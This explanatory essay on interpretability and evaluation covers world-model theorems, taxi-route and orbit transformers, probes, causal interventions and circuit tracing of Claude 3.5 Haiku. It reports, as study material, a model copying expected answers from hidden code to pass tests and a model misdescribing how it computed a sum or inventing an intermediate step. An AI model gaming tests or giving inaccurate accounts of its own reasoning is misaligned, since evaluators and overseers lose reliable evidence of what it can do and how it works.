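Unlike with the Clock and Pizza networks, an evaluator can see without examining the model's activations that it took a different route. A record of the model's actions can reveal that it copied an expected answer out of hidden code, but a pass or fail score leaves this out. The record cannot show how the model would have done on the same tasks if it had not cheated. METR instead judged the model's abilities using other test results from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress, and concluded that it was probably not far ahead of the best existing systems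 at software and research tasks.

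## What well-chosen behavioural tests can reveal

Carefully chosen behavioural tests can reveal more about an agent than how well it scores. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) gives the strongest result of this kind. It proves that if an agent is good enough at a wide enough range of goals, an observer can work out how its environment behaves from the agent's choices alone.

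### Recovering a world model from choices

Researchers use the term "world model" for many things, including video generators and learned simulators, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes. Richens and colleagues use a narrower definition, for environments in which each action in each state has some probability of leading to each possible next state. Their *world model* is an estimate of these *transition probabilities* with limited error. For example, a robot's estimate that a sticky door opens on 70% of pushes is one entry in such a model.

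The agent receives a goal and tries to achieve it. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. The number of steps in the longest sequence is the goal's *depth*, *n*. The agent's *regret* is how far it falls short of the best possible agent, which Richens and colleagues express as a failure rate, δ. For every goal up to depth *n*,

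agent's chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible chance of success

If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, an agent with a δ of 0.25 must succeed at least 60% of the time.

The proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that its probabilities never change, and that every state can be reached from every other. It also assumes that the agent has at least two actions, can always see the current state, and doesn't choose at random. It assumes nothing about how the agent works or how it learned.

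To find out about the sticky door, an observer can offer the robot a choice between two goals:

- press a red button, then push the door 10 times and have it open at most *k* times
- press a blue button, then push the door 10 times and have it open more than *k* times

The robot can't influence how often the door opens, so its only decision is which button to press. The observer asks again with different values of *k*.

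| *k* | Chance of at most *k* openings | Chance of more than *k* openings | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Blue |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Blue |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Red |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Red |

The best possible robot switches to red when *k* reaches 7, so the observer can infer, without watching the door, that it opens about 7 times in 10. A robot with a δ of 0.5 might switch at 6, 7 or 8, so its choices give a rougher estimate. Asking about more pushes makes the estimate more precise, and repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state gives a complete world model.

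If *P* is the true probability and *P̂* is the estimate, the error is at most

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*) ÷ ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

The limit is loosest when *P* is 0.5:

| Goal depth | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0.071 | 0.100 | 0.224 |
| 10,001 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.022 |

Tests can recover accurate probabilities even from an agent with only a tenth of the best possible success rate, if it keeps up that rate on very long goals. The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover. For an event with a probability of 1 in 1,000, the limit on the error at a depth of 101 is about 0.0045 even when δ is 0. That is more than four times the probability, so the agent might contain no information about the event.

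The observer knows the goals, having set them, and so avoids the difficulty that Armstrong and Mindermann found in working out what someone wants. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that, without further assumptions, nobody can recover both an agent's goal and its model of the world from behaviour alone.

### Agents that look only one step ahead

Richens and colleagues also consider *myopic* agents, which pursue only goals that they must achieve immediately after their first action. They prove that we cannot narrow down any transition probability from the choices of a myopic agent, even an optimal one.

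A robot has to ring a bell by pulling one of two levers. If the levers work equally well, pulling the left one is optimal whether both ring the bell 10% of the time or 90% of the time. An observer who sees the robot pull the left lever therefore can't rule out either figure. The same reasoning applies to any environment and any set of choices, because all of an agent's immediate choices are optimal if its actions all have the same effects. Longer goals reveal more because they let the observer ask about repeated trials, as in the choice between "at most 6 openings" and "more than 6".

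### How far the theorem applies to real agents

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of their procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The average error was 0.171 for agents with 500 steps of experience and goals of depth up to 10, and 0.031 for agents with 10,000 steps and goals of depth up to 200. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to them, but the procedure still worked well. However, the agents planned with an explicit, built-in world model. The experiment shows that an observer can recover such a model from choices, but it doesn't test whether agents without a built-in model develop one.

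Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, consider agents whose choices depend only on the goal and the current state. They prove that, for any δ below 1, every such agent that is less than optimal will exceed δ on some sufficiently long goal. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which applies to goals up to a fixed depth. But it means we can't keep improving the estimate just by setting longer goals, because the agent may not maintain its success rate.

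Lu and colleagues therefore examine one transition at a time, using goals whose best success rate depends only on that transition. At a depth of 100, their method limited the error to 0.67 percentage points, compared with 5.31 for the original theorem. They also tested an agent in a maze with 625 cells. The agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when both were at transitions that had passed the check, but it often got stuck in loops when it had to collect a pen and paper from places that had failed.

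The check requires the true transition probability, or a good estimate of it, so it tests whether an agent knows something that the examiner already knows. Lu and colleagues prove that it is hard to test an agent without this knowledge, because if the agent does badly on a set of goals, we can always construct a false model of its environment in which the same behaviour would count as competent. Poor results also leave it unclear whether the agent has a bad model or plans badly with a good one, which is the problem we had with test-takers A and B.

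Other work relaxes the theorem's assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that choose partly at random and observe only part of their environment. For these agents δ has to be below 0.5, because an agent with a higher failure rate could choose at random every time, and its choices would reveal nothing. Cifuentes also shows that simpler choices are enough, such as one between a run of successes and a run of failures. *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* (Goyal and Yadav) proves a related result for partly hidden environments that the observer can reset.

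*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) objects that the theorem's goals seem unnatural, since few people would ask a robot to make a door open at most six times in ten. The paper instead measures how much information the best policy for a single reward gives about the environment. Such a policy gives only partial information.

### From the policy to the inside of the agent

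The theorem shows that a capable agent's policy contains a world model but, as Richens and colleagues note, it does not show that the agent plans with one. An earlier companion theorem recovers a model of causes and effects from an agent's behaviour. *Math for AI safety* similarly notes that this theorem does not establish whether or how the agent represents that model.

Three robots could press the same buttons in the door test. The first stores the number 0.7 and calculates which outcome is more likely. The second stores a rule for each number of pushes, such as "with 10 pushes, press red if *k* is 7 or more". The third has a list of every goal the observer might set, with a button next to each. The observer recovers the same probability from all three, but only the first robot stores it as a number that it could use for another purpose, such as estimating how long it will take to get through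 the door. (A limit on memory could rule out the third robot, as it ruled out a complete table of conversations.)

Cifuentes's result makes the gap even clearer. In environments where every state looks the same to the agent, it can still be optimal if it chooses its first action correctly and then moves at random. It has to know which outcome is more likely, but it need not track where it is, and it may achieve a goal without knowing it. Cifuentes finds this counterintuitive and suggests defining goals by what the agent can observe. With goals defined this way, an optimal agent would not always need to know the underlying environment.

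The theorem does establish that the robot must contain information about the door in some form, since without it the robot could press the right buttons only by luck. The information must also affect the robot's choices, since the observer finds it in them. But it need not be in one place, or in a form that the robot could use for anything else.

### Questions that separate rival explanations

Examiners cannot test a language model on every goal the theorem requires, but they can use the same basic method of looking for questions to which rival mechanisms would produce different answers.

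An examiner might think an adding program is equally likely to be a table of single-digit sums or a column adder. Either would get 99% of single-digit sums right, allowing for occasional faults. After 1,000 single-digit sums, the odds would probably still be about even, because both explanations predict the same results. If the examiner then asks for 37 + 48, a column adder has a 99% chance of answering 85, while the table has, say, a 1% chance of guessing it. A correct answer would move the odds to 99 to 1 in favour of the column adder.

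Wrong answers can be as informative as right ones. If a pupil says that 37 + 48 is 75 and 26 + 15 is 31, both answers are 10 too low, so the pupil probably forgot to carry. Another pupil who answers 84 and 40, each 1 too low, has probably miscounted. Both pupils score zero but need different help. Response times can provide similar clues.

A detour tests whether someone knows more than their usual route. A commuter who has memorised a list of turns and one who knows the streets will both get to work on an ordinary day. If a road closes, the one who memorised the turns will probably get lost.

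### A taxi model with an incoherent map

Vafa and colleagues used detours to test transformers in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They converted taxi rides in Manhattan into lists of turns and trained the models to predict the next turn from the start, the destination and the turns so far. The true street map had 4,580 intersections. The most accurate model, trained on random routes between the start and destination, chose legal turns 99% of the time.

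The researchers then reconstructed the street map that the model's routes implied, and it looked very little like Manhattan. When they overrode about three-quarters of the model's moves to force it away from its destination, its routes became much worse. Another test used pairs of routes that reached the same intersection with the same destination still to come. It checked whether the model accepted the same onward routes in both cases, as it should if it represents them as the same place.

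Vafa and colleagues concluded that the models' maps were incoherent. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) later used the same 91 million random routes to train a transformer with a different objective. The map reconstructed from this transformer was visibly closer to the real one. According to the paper, accuracy on the next turn is a poor guide to the quality of a world model.

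Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, in *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), examined the internals of the model trained on random routes and found an accurate map. They could read 99.6% of intersections from its activations with at least 90% accuracy. The model also used this information. When the researchers changed its internal position to an intersection next to the destination, it made the right move to get there. This worked in at least one test case for 99.3% of the intersections they could test.

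Beckmann and colleagues traced the model's errors to its losing track of its position on the map. Its internal patterns for different intersections overlap, so when the signal for the current position weakens, the pattern for a wrong intersection can become stronger. Most of these slips do not show in the model's turns, because intersections with the same legal turns have similar patterns, and so a turn that is legal at the wrong intersection is usually legal at the right one.

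The model's errors in tracking its position were most serious after at least 60 moves, when it was still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such positions made up 0.1% of those in familiar conditions and 5.4% of those in the test used to reconstruct the map. The model made an illegal turn on 8.5% of rides in that test and on 25.6% of rides with forced detours.

Beckmann and colleagues also checked 146 pairs of routes that met at the same intersection. The model's activations gave the correct intersection for both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the test of onward routes. Those pairs failed because the model lost track of its location later in the complete rides, which were long and unusual, not because it represented the shared intersection as two different places.

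The 2024 tests showed that the model navigated unreliably in unfamiliar conditions, which its 99% accuracy had hidden. But the explanation drawn from them was wrong, because the model had an accurate map and could not always use it.

A further behavioural test, comparing errors on short and long rides, might have pointed to the right explanation. If the model's map included a street that doesn't exist, we would expect the model to try to turn into it even on short, familiar rides. If the model was losing track of its position, the errors should be concentrated in long rides to distant destinations, as Beckmann and colleagues found.

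### Predicting orbits without Newton's laws

Johannes Kepler described the shapes of the planets' orbits and how fast the planets move along them. Isaac Newton later explained these orbits by a force of gravity, which is proportional to the product of the two masses and falls with the square of the distance between them. Kepler's laws are enough to predict where Mars will be next month. Newton's law also implies that the Sun's pull on Mars would be a quarter as strong if Mars were twice as far away.

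More questions about orbits would therefore not show whether a model had learned about gravity. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa et al., 2025) instead uses a test called an *inductive bias probe*, which gives a trained model a small amount of information about a new task and examines how it extrapolates. A model that has learned Newtonian mechanics should extrapolate according to Newton's laws.

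A transformer trained on planetary motion predicted the planets' paths very accurately. When it was adapted to predict forces, its answers did not follow Newton's law, and a search for a formula that matched them found one that made no physical sense. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up paper, notes that gravitational forces failed to emerge even in a model the size of GPT-2 trained on 20 billion tokens, and that the reason was unclear.

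The probe has some practical value, since models that did better on such probes also adapted better to new tasks that depended on the same world model. The failure is good evidence that the transformer does not readily apply Newton's law to new questions. It is weaker evidence that nothing in the network corresponds to gravity, because a small amount of training might not bring out information stored in an awkward form. The taxi model is a reason for caution about this second conclusion.

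### Do more capable models represent the world alike?

These experiments each test particular models. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose a more general link between ability and representation. They argue that neural networks are becoming more alike in how they represent data and are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. If the hypothesis is right, high scores on a wide range of tasks would be evidence about a model's representations as well as its answers.

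To test this, Huh and colleagues compare which items two models place close together (*Brain-Language Model Alignment*, 2025). One way is to count shared neighbours. For example, a vision model might place a photograph of a cat closest to photographs of a tiger, a fox and a dog. If a language model places the cat's caption closest to the captions for the tiger, the dog and a sofa, the models share two neighbours out of three. Averaging this fraction over many items gives a score for the pair of models. Huh and colleagues report that larger vision and language models are more alike in which items they place close together, even though one kind learns from images and the other from text.

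This finding depends partly on the measure. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) says that the link between performance and similarity appears only when researchers count shared neighbours. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Gröger and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the growing similarity may also partly reflect a growing number of possible chance correlations. Similarly, someone who compares more pairs of strangers will find a closer resemblance, even if people are not becoming more alike.

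Other critics accept that the representations are similar but question the explanation. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) asks what the models are supposed to be converging on. It can't be the events in the world, because events are not representations.

A more definite candidate, which the paper also discusses, is a representation that records how often events occur together compared with chance. For two events *a* and *b*, this is

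log(*P*(*a*, *b*) ÷ (*P*(*a*) × *P*(*b*)))

If rain appears in 10% of scenes, umbrellas appear in 10%, and both appear in 5%, they occur together five times as often as chance would predict. A model could record this correlation without recording what would happen if someone opened an umbrella. It would then not have a world model in Richens and colleagues' sense, which must represent the effects of actions.

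*The Concept of Representation in ML* objects that similarity scores cannot show what a representation is about. Suppose two models both respond to small dogs seen at dusk as they do to cats. Their similarity scores would be the same whether both represented "cat" and mistook the dogs for cats, or both represented "cat or small dog at dusk".

The two skull networks and the proof about models with nearly identical outputs also show that good performance does not guarantee similar representations. The hypothesis could still hold as a claim about a trend among large models trained on broad data. But even two models with identical representations might process them differently, as the Clock and Pizza algorithms do.

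## What looking inside adds, and where it too falls short

Behavioural tests exposed the taxi model's errors, but researchers had to examine its activations to find out what caused them. Internal evidence can also distinguish mechanisms that produce the same behaviour, as it did for the two networks that draw the same skull.

### Reading a state and changing it

Suppose an engineer has two boxes that add any two numbers up to 99. One uses column addition, and the other looks up each sum in a table of 10,000 entries. They give the same answers at the same speed. She opens them to find out which one carries digits, but finds only unlabelled cells containing numbers.

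She starts with a probe:

1. She runs 1,000 random sums through a box and records the contents of every cell partway through each one.
2. She labels a sum "carry" if its last digits add up to 10 or more, and "no carry" otherwise.
3. She trains the probe on 800 of the sums. It multiplies each cell's number by a weight, adds up the results and predicts "carry" if the total is above a threshold. Training sets the weights and the threshold.
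4. She tests the probe on the other 200 sums. Of the 100 possible pairs of last digits, 45 need a carry, so a probe that always predicted "no carry" would be right about 55% of the time.

The probe gets all 200 right for both the column adder, which keeps the carried digit in one of its cells, and the table box, which never carries. The table box stores the digits of both numbers before it looks up their sum, so the probe can add the last digits itself. For 37 + 48 they add up to 15, which is above a threshold of 9.5, so the probe reports a carry.

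The probe's success shows that both boxes hold the information, but not which box carries. Baker and colleagues point out that researchers who use such a probe assume that the information is relevant to the system's task and that a weighted sum is a usable format. Both assumptions are reasonable for the table box, yet it doesn't carry. Barez and colleagues write that probing studies, which flourished between 2016 and 2019, produced a rich catalogue of the information in networks' activations, but that researchers still need to consider carefully what they can conclude from its presence.

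The engineer's next step is a causal intervention:

1. She runs 37 + 48 and gets 85.
2. She works out what should happen if the box carries. Removing the carried 1 should lower the answer by 10, to 75.
3. She runs the sum again, pauses it, changes what the probe reads, and lets the box finish.

In the column adder, changing the carried 1 to a 0 during 37 + 48 changes the answer from 85 to 75. Putting a 1 in the same cell during 32 + 41 changes the answer from 73 to 83. In the table box, she can change the probe's reading only by changing a stored digit. If she lowers the 8 to a 2, the probe reports no carry, but the box looks up 37 + 42 and answers 79. The intervention changes the answer in both boxes, so she can tell them apart only by checking for the predicted 75.

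An intervention that changes nothing is harder to interpret. Suppose the column adder keeps a copy of the carried digit in a second cell. If no later step reads the copy, changing it has no effect. But if the box adds 1 whenever either cell contains a 1, removing the 1 from just one cell also has no effect, even though the box reads both. The engineer would have to remove the 1 from both cells at once to see an effect.

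In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) intervened in this way on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". They then suppressed its internal patterns for Texas and activated those for California, which they had found using a similar question about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", so it had evidently used the state as an intermediate step. The researchers also found direct connections from Dallas to Austin, which suggests that a shortcut was operating alongside the two-step route and that either could have produced the answer "Austin".

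### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Single units in a language model often have several unrelated functions, which makes them hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a network that is easier to interpret to imitate part of one such model. It has 30 million *features*, units that are inactive most of the time and often respond to a recognisable concept. For a given input, they drew a graph of how the active features influenced one another and the model's answer. They removed the weaker links and grouped features with related meanings by hand.

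To interpret the features involved in addition, they gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which sums activated each feature. For 36 + 59, they found two main paths running in parallel:

- **Approximate size:** a feature for adding a number near 36 to one near 60 activated a feature for sums near 92.
- **Last digit:** a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activated a feature for sums ending in 5.

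Together the paths gave 95. In simplified form, the method is to choose the number with the right last digit that is closest to the estimate. Here that number is 95, which is 3 away from the estimate of 92, while 85 is 7 away. The method needs no carrying and works whenever the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum.

The last-digit feature was also active outside arithmetic questions, when the model predicted the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and 1959 + 36 is 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that the model uses the feature to work out last digits, rather than only as part of a memorised answer to "36 + 59".

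### The model's account of its own method

When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method taught in school. It said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. The researchers traced the answer 95 in that conversation and found the same features as before.

They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add through a separate process. In another of their examples, the model worked backwards from a target answer, inventing an intermediate result that would lead to it.

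A system's account of its own method is also behaviour, so it needs checking too, but it can suggest what to look for. If this model did carry the 1, some internal state should hold it, and removing that state should change the answer from 95 to 85. The graph contained the two parallel paths instead. However, the graph is incomplete, so the absence of a carrying step is weaker evidence than the presence of those paths. This is also a single example from a two-year-old model, so it does not show how often newer models misdescribe their methods.

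### Limits of the tracing method

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the inputs they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes and say that even those examples capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

The graphs describe the readable imitation, which does not match the original model exactly. The researchers fill the gaps with error terms that nobody can interpret. They also copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine where it takes information from, without explaining how those patterns arise. They therefore treat each graph as a source of hypotheses and test the important ones by intervening on the original model, as they did with Texas and California. If the method found nothing dangerous in a model, they would count this as only modest evidence that the model was safe.

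Outsiders can now check some of this work. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that draws the graphs for other companies' open models. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts the graphs, describes replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including Anthropic, EleutherAI and Google DeepMind.

One replication of circuit tracing used a task that other researchers had already partly explained. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", a model should continue with a number above 11. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien found units in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, that promote later years and suppress earlier ones. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports that circuit tracing also found relevant features. But one of the most influential favoured large numbers almost regardless of the starting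 year, so it promoted 62 even when the war began in 1790, whereas the units in the earlier study adjusted to the starting year. Goodfire selected its features using only the 1711 sentence and measured each one's effect separately, which may account for part of the difference. The replication is stronger evidence that circuit tracing finds relevant parts than that it correctly describes how they work together.

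### Thousands of explanations for one tiny network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the usual standards of mechanistic interpretability lead to a single explanation, using networks small enough to search very thoroughly.

Their first network has two hidden layers of three units each and computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which means it outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute XOR. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether only the first is 1 or only the second is. An explanation of the network has to specify the logical steps and the units that carry them out.

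The researchers tried two strategies. In the first, they looked for *circuits*, parts of the network that still give every correct answer when the rest is removed, and found 85. For each circuit, they then listed the ways to interpret its units as logical steps consistent with the recorded activations. There were 536 interpretations per circuit on average, and 45,543 in total.

One circuit can be interpreted in more than one way. As a simplified example, suppose two units each hold the number of inputs that are 1, and later units use them to compute the output.

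| Inputs | First unit | Second unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

We could read any value above 0.5 in the first unit as "at least one input is 1", and any value above 1.5 in the second as "both inputs are 1". The output is then 1 when the first statement is true and the second is false. We could also swap the two statements, so that the first unit means "both" and the second "at least one", and either reading fits every row.

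Interventions might rule out some readings, and the second strategy used them from the start. Méloux and colleagues began with a logical method and looked for units that matched its steps. To test a match, they copied the units' state from a run on one input into a run on another and checked whether the output changed as it would if the network used that method. They tried only two methods on this network, and both passed perfectly. The methods' steps could be matched to units in 159 ways.

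Larger networks had more explanations. As the number of units in each hidden layer rose from two to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had just one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had just one match. The researchers then trained a bigger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

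These counts may overstate the conflict between explanations, because Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible even if they describe the same method in different units. If a network does a calculation twice, both explanations could be true. Cutting away the rest of a network also shows what a part can do alone, which may differ from what it does in the intact network. The conflict between the two logical methods that passed the intervention tests is harder to dismiss, because their steps differ.

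It is unclear how far the result extends to large language models. Larger networks had more explanations, but networks trained on more tasks at once, up to four, had fewer. Language models are much larger and perform far more tasks, so one trend suggests they would have more explanations and the other suggests fewer. Méloux and colleagues accept that their networks are toys, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

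They consider several ways to narrow the choice of explanations. In their experiments, preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one, and they doubt that an explanation should be rejected for a completely different one just because it has one extra unit. A stricter standard would require an explanation to cover all of the network's internal states and to give a causal reason for leaving any part out. Researchers could also require an explanation to pass several kinds of test. Even so, there may be no unique explanation to find. Classical mechanics, for example, has two formulations, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, that posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions.

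### Weak signals can matter as much as strong ones

Researchers also have to decide which internal states to examine, and they often start with the strongest signals. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which this approach would mislead researchers.

A small network learned to answer two yes-or-no questions about a list of ones and zeros. The answer to the easy question was a *linear* feature of the list, meaning a weighted sum of the digits was enough to determine it. The hard question required a much more complicated combination of the digits. After training, the network answered both perfectly, including for lists it had not seen.

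Lampinen and colleagues then examined the layer just before the output. The easy answer accounted for more than 50% of the *variance* (how much the layer's activity differed from one list to another), and the hard answer for only about 5%. Yet the network used both answers in the same way, with one final yes-or-no step for each question.

Variance depends on the square of a signal's size, so a signal only about 3.2 times as large as another has ten times the variance. The last layer can make up for a weak signal by giving it a larger weight. A signal's share of the variance therefore measures how prominent it is, but not how much the answers depend on it.

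The order of learning partly caused this gap. Networks tend to learn simple features first, and the gap narrowed when the researchers taught the hard question first. A network can also represent a complicated feature in several different ways, which spreads its signal more thinly. Lampinen and colleagues report similar biases in transformers and in networks that process images.

These biases also affect comparisons between networks. A network trained on both questions looked very similar to one trained only on the easy question, and very different from one trained only on the hard question. Another possible explanation for the growing similarity between large models that Huh and colleagues reported is therefore that the models agree mainly on the easiest features.

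Causal interventions alone do not solve the problem, because researchers usually choose what to intervene on with the same methods that favour strong signals. They may therefore show that the easy feature matters without ever testing the hard one. A strong intervention on one feature can also mask the contribution of others, leading researchers to mistake one of several mechanisms for the only one.

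In the worst case, no feature would be easy to read. Lampinen and colleagues give the example of *homomorphic encryption*, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Every step is systematic, but the internal states look meaningless to anyone without the key. This method is too slow for many practical uses, which is one reason to expect brains and trained networks to use more readable formats.

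### Do we need a single explanation?

One reply to these difficulties is that an explanation only has to be useful. Méloux and colleagues discuss the view that researchers should judge explanations by how well they help people predict and control a system, and illustrate it with a recent dispute. Makelov and colleagues warned that some interventions might activate dormant pathways, which a network does not normally use, and so give a false picture of how it works. Wu and colleagues replied, in part, that explanations found with their method still allow people to predict and manipulate the network.

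Whether this reply is enough depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to stop a model from giving a certain answer can use any explanation that reliably predicts which change will stop it. But two explanations may make the same predictions about every change tested so far and different predictions about a new one, just as the small table and column addition give the same answers until someone asks for 37 + 48. Finding out whether a model carries digits when it adds requires ruling out explanations in which it doesn't, however useful they are.

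Researchers disagree about what looking inside a network should achieve. Barez and colleagues contrast an ambitious approach, which aims to understand a network's mechanisms completely, with a pragmatic one, which judges methods by their results on particular safety tasks. They also list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding as one of the field's risks. A pragmatic researcher can reduce that risk by reporting the conditions under which an explanation has worked, and by stating as fact only what all the explanations not yet ruled out have in common.

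### Combining the two kinds of evidence

Another reply is that behavioural and internal tests together rule out more candidate explanations than either does alone. Suppose a box of unknown design answers 7 + 8 and 37 + 48 correctly, and an engineer finds a cell where changing a 1 to a 0 lowers the second answer from 85 to 75. She repeats the change on other sums that need a carry, and the answer always falls by 10.

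| Candidate | Answers 7 + 8 correctly | Answers 37 + 48 correctly | Has a carried digit to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of 100 sums | Yes | No | No |
| Table of 10,000 sums | Yes | Yes | No |
| Counting on | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rough size and last digit | Yes | Yes | No |
| Column addition | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The answers rule out only the small table, and the intervention leaves column addition as the only candidate on the list. But the intervention doesn't show whether the box finds each single-digit sum by looking it up or by counting. The engineer still needs behavioural tests to find out whether the box adds longer numbers correctly, because a carry that works between the first two columns might not work between the next two.

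Researchers can also use behaviour to work out what to look for inside a system, which is why Lampinen and colleagues recommend describing behaviour as completely as possible. Their network answered the hard question correctly, and anyone who knew this would know that the easy feature could not fully explain its behaviour, and could keep looking for the missing signal. A complete description is much harder to produce for a brain or a large language model, because nobody can list everything it can do.

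Barez and colleagues also discuss how behavioural and mechanistic evidence can work together, and propose a common framework for evaluating claims about mechanisms. They think behavioural safety measures are unreliable against sophisticated failures such as deception, but say it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods can deal with them either.
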